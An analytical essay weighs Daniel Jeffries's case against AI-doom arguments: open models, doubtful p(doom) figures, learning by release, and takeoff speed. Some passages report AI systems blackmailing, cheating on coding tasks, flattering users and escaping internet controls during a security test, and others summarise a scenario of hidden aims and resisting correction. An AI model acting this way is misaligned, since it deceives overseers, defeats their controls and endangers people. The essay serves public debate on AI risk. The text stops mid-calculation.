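# Daniel Jeffries's arguments against AI doom

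## Who Daniel Jeffries is and what he argues against

Daniel Jeffries is a technologist and essayist who writes *Future History*, a newsletter about technology and the future. He founded and runs Kentauros AI, which develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). He was previously chief intelligence officer of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Since early 2023, when he published his essay "Let's Speed Up AI", he has argued that fears of human extinction by AI rest on bad reasoning and lead to bad laws. Critics of those fears often call the people who hold them "doomers", usually dismissively, as Jeffries does.

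Jeffries objects most to limits on open-source AI. He uses the term loosely, for models whose weights anyone can download, ideally with the code and training data. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, change it and share it.

### From Red Hat to Kentauros AI

Jeffries came to AI from the long fight over Linux, the operating system whose source code anyone may read and change. He recalls in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that he started working with it in 1998, when recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He answered that Solaris would not exist in ten years, though he concedes that it still does, with a market share he puts at 0.91%. He joined Red Hat, a pioneer in selling open-source software to businesses, when it had about 1,400 employees,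 and pitched Linux to older system administrators who told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. For a time he also repaired Windows servers for a living, and he remembers them as hideously unstable. He hears the administrators' argument again from AI companies that say powerful models are safe only in their own hands, and much of his later writing builds on that comparison.

Jeffries was a popular blogger before he was an AI executive. Rise of AI's *Daniel Jeffries*, a speaker profile, lists more than 50,000 followers on Medium, a tutorial series called "Learning AI If You Suck at Math" and several widely shared essays on cryptocurrency. By the time of that profile, he was chief technology evangelist at Pachyderm, a data-science company that Hewlett Packard Enterprise later bought.

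While at Pachyderm, he also led the AI Infrastructure Alliance, a consortium of start-ups selling tools that other companies use to build AI. Its 21 core founding members, including Pachyderm, had raised over $200 million from investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Help Net Security's *AI Infrastructure Alliance brings together top technologists across the AI spectrum* quoted Jeffries, the group's director, on development teams "stopped dead in their tracks" by tools that did not fit together. AI Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Alliance* still named him as managing director in May 2026. An event notice on Meetup says he also founded Practical AI Ethics and announces his talk on how companies can put AI ethics into practice, so he was thinking about harm from AI well before he began writing against the doomers.

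Jeffries's work at Stability AI was more general management than research. When the podcast host Joey Korenman, in *AI*, asked him what a chief intelligence officer does, Jeffries joked that his job in the world was "thinking for folks" and called himself a jack of all trades with a good sense of business, law, communications and technology. He described neural networks as a way past the limits of hand-written rules, since nobody can write down what a cat looks like, and he thought of the resulting systems as narrow tools. He said there are many kinds of intelligence, and gave the example of a squirrel, which does not think like a person but is clever at getting into gardens because it is optimized for that. On this view, a more capable machine is better at its particular job but not necessarily a rival to humans in general.

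Stability AI had built its business on openness. In May 2023 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it was committed to releasing its models openly, so that developers could freely use, integrate and adapt them (Stability AI, 2023). Jeffries later founded Kentauros AI. In TWIML AI's *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It* (2024), he discussed the faults of AI agents at the time and his own design, which he calls "big brain, little brain, tool brain". He also writes "Clear Windows", a series for the online magazine Freethink, which presents it as an alternative to the "dystopian technophobia" of the television series *Black Mirror*. Openness is his main theme there too. In *A memo from the future*, written in 2025 and set in 2069, he credits openness with the golden ages of Athens, Rome and Song China.

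Jeffries has spent his career in open-source software and AI products, and strict limits on open models would hurt businesses of that kind. This is a reason to check his facts, but a poor reason to dismiss his arguments. The same goes for the large AI companies, which he accuses of wanting licences to keep competitors out. Even if he is right about their motives, open release of a very capable model might still be dangerous.

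### The case he attacks

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk begins with the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wrote that new systems were beginning to match and exceed humans across many cognitive domains, and he urged humanity not to build superintelligence at all. The argument's next step is that an AI system may end up with aims its developers never intended, because they don't write its aims into it directly but train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Researchers have not solved alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, because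 both would help it with almost any goal. If it were also much better than people at planning and persuasion, they might not get a second chance to fix its aims. Some proponents add a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days to months, which would be too quick for society to correct its mistakes. The argument also works with a slower rise, if people hand over control before they notice that the system's aims are wrong.

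The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares, its president, told The Atlantic for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. Jeffries never names Soares in the open-source essay, but he criticizes a figure that he attributes to MIRI's president. The figure is a p(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

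Jeffries sums up his opponents' basic idea as "intelligence and being nice don't always line up", which is a fair summary of the step about goals. He then has them conclude that nobody should take any chance until someone can guarantee that AI will always do exactly what people want, which makes their case more extreme than it has to be. A person can think the danger is far too high without asking for it to be zero. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, also hostile, describes the doomers' position differently. It points out that "artificial general intelligence" can mean anything from an effectively omniscient machine to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right, and that the doomers mean the first. This matters to Jeffries's argument because most of his examples of AI going wrong involve chatbots and cars.

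He also regards the prediction of doom as unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be false. This leads him to compare it to religion. A writer for the Social Science Research Council has similarly compared AI doomers to older millenarian movements, which expect an imminent, total transformation or end of the world.

### The fight over open models in 2023

Jeffries published "It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again" in the autumn of 2023. In it, he describes how OpenAI trained part of DALL-E 3, the image generator it announced that September. By 31 October, readers of nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture, were discussing a forwarded copy.

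Jeffries was responding to a series of proposals to license or restrict powerful models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially". Britain held an international summit on AI safety at the start of November. In a newsletter that week, reproduced by OpenUK (2023), Politico divided the industry into a camp that leaned towards closed models, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, and a camp developing open ones, which included EleutherAI, Stability AI and Meta. It placed people worried about existential risk in the first camp.

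Jeffries saw an illegitimate alliance there. He says a "loosely knit" group wants to make open-source AI illegal or burden it with paperwork. According to him, some members run companies and want rules that only rich companies can meet. He singles out the founder of Inflection AI, a start-up with 22,000 of the most advanced AI chips, but doesn't quote any proposal the founder made. He says others come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put money and people into AI safety. Jeffries introduces the movement through Sam Bankman-Fried, its disgraced cryptocurrency donor. If the group wins, he writes, the public will get only models that sit behind corporate firewalls and repeat official talking points.

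Ng (2023) shared his alarm and, in *Keep Open Source Free!*, took much the same message to the World Economic Forum that November, arguing that governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle its development. But "illegal" overstates what some of their opponents wanted. Seger and colleagues wanted to hold back only certain highly capable models, and they looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness where release was too risky. Jeffries also leaves out a source of pressure for a ban that did not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence. Malcolm (2023), in *Re*, a sympathetic reply on the mailing list, counted disgust at AI-generated sexual images of children among the biggest obstacles to open-source AI. By his reading, 50 US attorneys general and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had called for bans on that ground.

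The essay's main claim is that open-source AI will make the world safer. Jeffries bases this on the record of open-source software. He says that it underlies 90% of the world's programs, that Linux runs every major cloud and nearly every supercomputer, and that developers started 52 million new open-source projects on GitHub in 2022. He thinks open-source software succeeded because so many people could look for its flaws. Cryptographers publish the algorithms that protect state secrets for the same reason, since an algorithm checked only by its inventors tends to fail once hackers attack it.

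Jeffries also argues that secrecy protects less than people suppose. He cites Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, which leaked the personal data of half the country, by his estimate, and is still in business. Thieves can steal a company's model just as they can steal its database. Even without a break-in, a company can stop deserving trust as its people leave and others replace them. This is probably the strongest part of the essay. It is an argument against any plan that relies on a few firms staying both honest and secure, and readers who take existential risk seriously have as much reason to worry about that as Jeffries does.

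The comparison with Linux is weaker. One reader objected under the essay that an AI model is more like a finished program without its source code, because developers seldom release the training code and data that others would need to rebuild it. The reader asked Jeffries whether he was defending open weights or true open source. A year later the industry was fighting over the same distinction, and Schneier (2024) defended a strict definition in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. The difference matters for safety because a programmer can find and correct a faulty line in Linux, but nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading billions of weights in that way. Open weights do let outsiders experiment on a model, and Jeffries says that open-source researchers lead in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these systems. So openness does help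 people find flaws in AI, but more slowly and with less certainty than the history of Linux suggests.

Another reader on the list, lynx (2023), doubted the history itself. In *Re*, a long and mostly hostile reply, lynx argued that open source spread because companies could not afford to do without it, which makes it cheap, not good. Google built Android on open code, lynx pointed out, and turned it into what lynx regards as a worldwide surveillance system.

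### What he concedes

For all the heat of the essay, Jeffries concedes a good deal in it. He accepts that people can misuse AI. His point is that they misuse most things: nobody bans Photoshop because someone can paste a celebrity's head on a naked body, or kitchen knives because of the occasional stabbing. He writes that most of the people who want to stop open-source AI "are not bad people" and calls them "well intentioned extremists", a phrase he takes from a catalogue of stock villains. (lynx's answer was that the description fitted Jeffries as well.)

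Jeffries supports some regulation. Self-driving cars can kill, so he thinks their makers should meet a higher standard of risk assessment and be better able to explain what their systems do. He is also enthusiastic about the technology, and hopes that AI drivers will prevent at least half of the 1.35 million deaths on the world's roads each year. He objects to total bans, the licensing of AI labs and regulatory categories so broad that they lose their meaning. As an example of the last, he cites the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which he said put social-media algorithms in the same "high risk" class as self-driving cars. The European Parliament's version did list the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, but legislators dropped them from the law they adopted in 2024, so on this point the final text came closer to what he wanted.

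Jeffries accepts regulation of how AI is used. A car maker would be responsible for its car and a hospital for its diagnoses, while the underlying model would stay free for anyone to download. This is a sensible way to deal with harms from a particular product, and many people who worry about AI would agree with it. But it does not address the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which would come from the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it. Jeffries and his opponents really disagree about whether a sufficiently advanced AI system could have aims of its own, which a kitchen knife does not. If it could, rules for cars and hospitals would come too late. To support his side, Jeffries argues that the doomers' numbers are invented, that AI becomes safer through release into the world, and that the movement behind the warnings thinks like a cult.

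## Why he says estimates of AI doom are made up

Jeffries disputes the numbers in only a few paragraphs of the open-source essay. He credits the president of MIRI with the claim that AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone and that all AI research must therefore stop. Jeffries says the 95% comes from "nowhere," because no formula or statistical model produced it. He concludes that anyone who gives such a figure, whether 95% or 20%, is reporting a feeling, and that the figure is no more real than a made-up probability of an alien invasion tomorrow.

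Jeffries gives no source for the 95%, and it may not be Soares's own estimate. He quotes only a description of a "debate within the alignment community" about whether the chance is nearer 20% or 95%, which doesn't favor either figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Yudkowsky's estimate as over 95%, and *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against quoting p(doom), gives it as roughly 95 to 100%. Soares may well agree, given that he does not save for retirement, so attributing the figure to the wrong person would do little harm to Jeffries's argument.

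Jeffries combines three complaints about estimates of AI doom: nobody has a method for producing them, nothing could prove them wrong, and hardly anyone believes them. On the last point, he calls MIRI's circle an echo chamber within alignment research, which he describes as a tiny part of AI research, in turn a tiny part of humanity. The complaints are independent, since a guess made without a method can still turn out wrong, and a small group can be right.

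### The Münchhausen trilemma

Jeffries also calls his objection the Münchhausen trilemma. The German philosopher Hans Albert gave this name to an old problem about justification, after Baron Münchhausen, the hero of a book of tall tales, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. When someone gives a reason for a belief, a questioner can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. The answers can go on forever, circle back to something already said, or stop at an assumption that the speaker cannot prove. None of these proves the belief, so no belief has a final foundation.

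Jeffries says arguments for an AI apocalypse "fall squarely" into this trap. They do, but so does every other argument, including his own. He believes that releasing AI makes it safer because every technology has improved that way. If someone asks why AI should follow the pattern of earlier technologies, he can point to more past patterns, which is circular, or he can assume it. He thinks AI is worth the risk "because more intelligence is good", and gives no further reason. Albert concluded from the trilemma that people should treat all their beliefs as fallible and keep testing them, not that they should reject some and keep others.

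Jeffries also changes the problem as he states it, from an unproved assumption to a point that nobody can refute "because it hasn't or won't happen". Whether it will happen is the question in dispute. It is still reasonable to worry about whether evidence could ever count against the doomers, and other critics have developed that worry more carefully.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

His claim that there is no statistical model is false if taken literally. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% from a chain of conditional probabilities, allowing for large uncertainty about them. A model like this helps people see where they disagree, but someone still has to guess the probability of each step. With five steps, a person who gives each one an 80% chance gets 33% overall, while someone who gives each one 50% gets 3%.

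In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the complaint in a form that is much harder to answer. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. Forecasters usually do this by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these helps much in judging whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

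A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have data on thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can extrapolate from them to estimate the risk from asteroids much larger than any that people have seen hit. Nobody has a theory of AI nearly as good. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if their estimates are right, they don't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

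That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

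A good track record can't settle whom to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate the risk of a rare disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better. They suspect that real forecasts of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make them.

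Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor don't go as far as Jeffries. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events, and object only when governments use such weak estimates to restrict people's freedom. This seems right. A minister judging whether a neighbouring country will invade has no table of identical cases, but some judgements are still better informed than others. A subjective probability states how confident someone is, given what they know. Jeffries is not far off in calling it a feeling, but his further claim that it is based on "absolutely nothing more" doesn't follow.

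Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is less convincing. They want governments to adopt policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a good rule for most laws but less so when a mistake might be irreversible.

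### Could anything prove the doomers wrong?

Cosmos Institute argues that no outcome could refute an estimate of p(doom). In its example, a researcher puts p(doom) at 30%. If AI goes well, the researcher can say there was a 70% chance of that, and if everyone dies, the researcher had warned of the risk. A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't be refuted either, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of them, so anyone can check whether it rained about 30% of the time. Nobody can do this with extinctions, so the number is untestable, though people may be able to test the reasons behind it.

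*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case, makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that people can study now. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded the AI company Mechanize and say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. When today's chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained them to sound friendly, so this is weak evidence about their real aims. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could explain away any good behaviour like this, for example by saying that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

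Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. In an online appendix they list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and flattery by ChatGPT after an update. They think these fit their theory that training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that all six are recognizably human vices, and so count against the theory. But if evidence from existing models can count against the theory, it isn't unfalsifiable. One commenter also observed that an AI system's aims needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be a disaster too.

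Barnett and colleagues' historical argument is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models. Their critics say they did not foresee that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said their theory had allowed for it. The remedy is to say in advance what should happen if the theory is right. Cosmos Institute recommends this in place of p(doom). Its examples are predictions that certain training methods will produce deceptive behaviour and that models above some level of ability will resist correction.

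Predictions of this kind can fail, so the doomers' case is more open to evidence than Jeffries says. But even when such a prediction comes true, it may not settle the argument. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the AI start-up Hugging Face's systems. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that some AI researchers saw this and similar break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while some security experts saw a faster version of an old problem. Anthropic first blamed its own incidents mainly on operational failures, and later put more weight on the models' recklessness.

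### How small is the group?

Few AI researchers put the chance of doom at 95%, but many think it is well above zero. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They released the results a few months after Jeffries wrote. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, counts 1,321 answers to it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in an *FAQ* that reports a median of 5% on three of its four related questions and 10% on the other. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw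 at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 20% estimate that Jeffries mocks is high for the field, but not extreme.

Surveys that ask about worries instead of probabilities give results closer to Jeffries's view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their single biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. About 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future. The two surveys' findings are still compatible, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fraud next year.

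Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture of views among 111 experts. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstated them. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps people stop dismissing the arguments once they know them, or perhaps only worried people bother to read them. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

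Some people who give high estimates now work at the companies building the most advanced AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. However, Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that he considered current risks low. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

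Jeffries could fairly reply that safety researchers are the community he accuses of being an echo chamber. They read the same arguments and talk to one another, so their estimates aren't independent. They also don't all estimate the same thing. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), gave a figure of "maybe 20%" that includes serious disruption short of extinction.

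| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% (median) | Kauk |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
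| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption within a year | About 20% | Wennerberg |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |

Kauk's main experiment gives some support to the charge that these estimates echo one another. He put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist.

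### "A risk worth taking"

Even if every published estimate were worthless, the risk would not be zero, and people would still have to decide what to do about it. Jeffries decides that AI is "a risk worth taking" and compares it to driving. He puts a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 93, and points out that people get into cars anyway.

But car deaths happen to different people at different times, while extinction would kill everyone at once. After car deaths, the rest of society survives to count the dead, which is how we know the figure is 1 in 93, and to build safer cars and roads. Jeffries praises free societies for letting people take on risk for themselves. People who are nervous about driving can take the train, but nobody could opt out of a risk of extinction.

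He also uses road deaths to show what excessive caution would cost. If AI cut the 1.35 million deaths a year to a quarter, the most he hopes for, it would save about 1.01 million lives a year. Jeffries doesn't weigh this against the risk of extinction, but his figures are enough for a rough calculation, which is not in his essay. Suppose that delaying AI by a year puts off the whole benefit by a year and so costs 1.01 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by an amount *p*, where:

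*p* × 8.2 billion = 1.01 million

This makes *p* about 0.012 percentage points, or 1 in 8,100. The year's delay would have to remove only about one four-hundredth of the risk for someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median of 5%, or about one thirtieth for someone who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38%.

This crude calculation ignores future generations, which would favour delay if counted, and new medicines, which would favour speed. If AI saved ten million lives a year, the break-even point would rise to about 0.12 percentage points, or 1 in 820. A delay might also do nothing for safety, or make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do. They also warn that multiplying made-up probabilities by enormous stakes can seem to justify almost any policy. But a pause on the most powerful general systems might not delay self-driving cars at all, because they don't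 need superintelligence.

For Jeffries to be right, a delay must reduce the risk by less than the break-even point, whatever that is. When he says that AI is worth the risk, he too is judging without a formula how likely doom is and how much caution would help.

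## Learning from release, and doubts about a sudden rogue superintelligence

Jeffries thinks a delay would do little for safety, because people make a technology safe by using it. In the open-source essay, he says the biggest problem with most of his opponents' arguments is the idea that researchers can fix AI in isolation. He mocks the idea that they would find a perfect solution and publish it, and the whole world would happily adopt it. He would rather put AI into the real world, find out what goes wrong and repair it. He adds that the more openly developers do this, the more people will work on the problem.

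### Finding faults in public

One of Jeffries's examples is the video game Elden Ring. When it came out, players posted videos showing how to collect 100,000 runes, the game's currency, about half an hour into playing. He says people look for loopholes in political systems and office politics in the same way, and no company can think of them all beforehand. He argues that even a million of the best hackers and thieves working together would miss some.

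As soon as OpenAI put ChatGPT on the internet, people broke its rules and mocked it for confidently making up answers. Jeffries says they had become OpenAI's unpaid testers. The company watched the failures they posted, improved the model and built better guardrails around it. He thinks OpenAI could have tested a chatbot in private for a decade without learning as much.

He also argues that the problems people imagine are usually not the ones they get. He quotes a Fortune article in which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, recalled the company's fears about GPT-3, an earlier language model. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. Jeffries says the company was just as bad at foreseeing the benefits, and didn't know people wanted to write programs with the model until it noticed them doing so.

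These examples show that a company learns things from its users that it would not have learned alone. Jeffries treats public use and openness as a single remedy, but the examples are much weaker evidence for open models, because OpenAI got its feedback without publishing the weights of either system. It ran both on its own servers, where it could see what people were doing, change the model and cut off anyone who abused it. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets outsiders experiment on the model itself, but gives up most of that control. Strangers can run the model in private, and the developer can't recall their copies.

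The GPT-3 story has another weakness. OpenAI was always more likely to catch spam than propaganda, because spammers want people to see what they produce, while a competent propagandist doesn't want anyone to notice that a machine wrote it.

### "Let's Speed Up AI"

Jeffries had already made this argument in "Let's Speed Up AI". In an 8 February blog post, *An Interesting View of AI Deployment*, Arnold (2023) summed up the 5,000-word essay as "Go faster" and compared Jeffries to someone strapping a jet pack on a downhill skier. Arnold quotes a sentence that Jeffries later reused in the open-source essay. In it, Jeffries blames society's falling tolerance of risk for the idea that people can imagine every problem in advance. In the later essay, he says this tolerance began to fall in the 1800s because people grew richer and safer, so they had more to lose and started "playing not to lose".

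Arnold was unsure about this, and remarked that technology has unanticipated consequences. Jeffries would agree, since his whole argument depends on this point. But if nobody can foresee how AI will go wrong, its failures may not all be small.

"Let's Speed Up AI" was a reply to an article urging a slowdown, which Arnold doesn't name. It may have been AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which Katja Grace had published about seven weeks earlier. The date and subject fit, but Jeffries says the article's basic premise is that doom is inevitable. Grace proposed trying to prevent dangerous machines at least while "the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". She also wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down. If Jeffries meant her article, he made its position sound more extreme than it was.

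Jeffries's view had barely changed by 2025, when he wrote in *Technophobia has a body count* that people make things safe by "building them, testing them, breaking them, and iterating". For example, he says that aviation had one passenger injury for every 15 billion miles flown in 2022, and he thinks engineers could have made supersonic jets just as safe if the public had let them continue. He also considers the harm done by stopping. By his figures, nuclear energy has killed fewer than 2,800 people in its history, while pollution from fossil-fuel power stations kills at least 1.1 million every year. In his account, American regulators who made reactors so hard to build were protecting people from the smaller danger.

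Jeffries is right that caution can kill, but another of his examples supports testing before release. He praises Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that delivered Covid vaccines in nine months. The government ordered doses before the clinical trials had finished, so that they could be ready when the regulator approved them. It took a large financial risk to save time, but still waited for the trials before giving the vaccines to the public. A government could likewise pay for fast AI development and require tests before release.

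Jeffries also says that good regulation "demands proof of harms in advance", but he thinks people discover a technology's harms only by using it. Together, these claims mean that a serious accident has to happen before anyone may make a rule to prevent others like it. Society can accept this for most products, as long as it survives the accident.

### When trial and error works

People can learn from release only if they notice the fault, can recover from the damage, and can repair the fault before a more dangerous version arrives. Aviation meets these conditions. People notice plane crashes, and even a terrible one kills only a tiny fraction of humanity. Investigators study the wreckage, and regulators can ground every plane of the same type while engineers redesign a part. ChatGPT's invented answers also met these conditions.

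The rogue superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would meet none of these conditions. It would have reason to hide its aims until nobody could stop it, and if it then killed everyone, nobody would be left to repair it or learn from the mistake. Jeffries lists many technologies that improved with use, but none of them killed everyone, so the list can't settle whether AI will improve in the same way.

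The blogger Scott Alexander made this point with a gambling example in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. Each bet is a good one, but a gambler who stakes everything on every toss has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake, the gambler would bet a fifth of their money at these odds, and would never bet all of it unless winning were certain.

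Alexander agrees with Jeffries that society should have taken more chances on technologies like nuclear power. If it tried ten of them and half went badly, some people would die in accidents and everyone else would benefit from the five that went well. But if humanity took ten gambles with its own survival, each at even odds, its chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024. So a person can fully share Jeffries's enthusiasm for past technology and still refuse to gamble on AI.

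Jeffries accepts a small version of the point in *No, AI won’t take all the jobs. Here’s why* (2025), where he warns that "you don't always get a second chance" with AI. One mistake can empty a bank account or, in medicine, kill a patient. He recommends having skilled people check the machine's work carefully before anyone relies on it. That is good advice, and his opponents want something similar for mistakes that could kill far more people.

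### Would AI improve slowly enough?

Jeffries could answer the objection by showing that AI will improve gradually, so that people always have time to correct it. In the open-source essay, he instead says that his opponents have watched *Terminator* too many times, and gives no argument about how fast an AI system could become superintelligent or whether it could escape control. The joke also misses their point, since a machine doesn't have to hate people to be dangerous to them.

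His essay on jobs comes closest to an argument for slow progress. He says AI agents run into endless unexpected cases in real workplaces, and that nobody can predict whether one will solve a problem at once or fail a thousand times. They are also expensive. Three engineers at his company used about $8,000 worth of AI a month at full price, though their subscriptions cost only $600. He expects an agent that works around the clock to cost between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. He also thinks progress must slow down in the end, because "every exponential curve eventually becomes an S curve", which rises steeply and then levels off.

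This is a reasonable argument against sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one against a fast takeoff. A high price would stop a restaurant from replacing its staff with AI, but it might not stop a rich laboratory from using AI to design better AI. Even if progress follows an S-curve, it could level off far above human ability. Jeffries seems to expect this, since in his essay set in 2069 he imagines living human neurons running "tomorrow's superintelligent systems".

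In that essay he is also far more excited about rapid improvement. He describes a cycle in which robots produce data as they work, the data trains better robots, and the process speeds up every quarter. He wants people to build such loops, trust them and get out of the way. "Once one robot knows something, they all do," he writes. That would spread useful skills such as housework, but it would be alarming if the robots learned something dangerous. Jeffries emphasizes friction when he answers people who fear AI, but acceleration when he describes his hopes for it. The two can coexist, because physical industries may speed up and still take decades to change. But he never explains why friction would hold back dangerous uses of AI more than useful ones.

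His point about checking is also a problem for his argument. Jeffries says that only someone already good at a task can tell whether an AI system has done it well. A doctor can check a diagnosis, and a senior programmer can check code. By the same reasoning, nobody would be qualified to check a system much better than every doctor and programmer. He adds that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, so reading it would not reliably solve the problem.

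Other writers address takeoff speed directly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the disputed claim that artificial agents will repeatedly improve themselves, their general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and the result will be a break in human history. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects this loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and end in a profound jump in ability. If that happens, Jeffries's method of learning from release may be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that, by default, there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

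Some recent work supports Jeffries's position better than his own essays do. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics of the feedback loop and finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long each cycle of the loop takes.

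A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor twice as capable. If every generation takes a year, capability doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time in years is then:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

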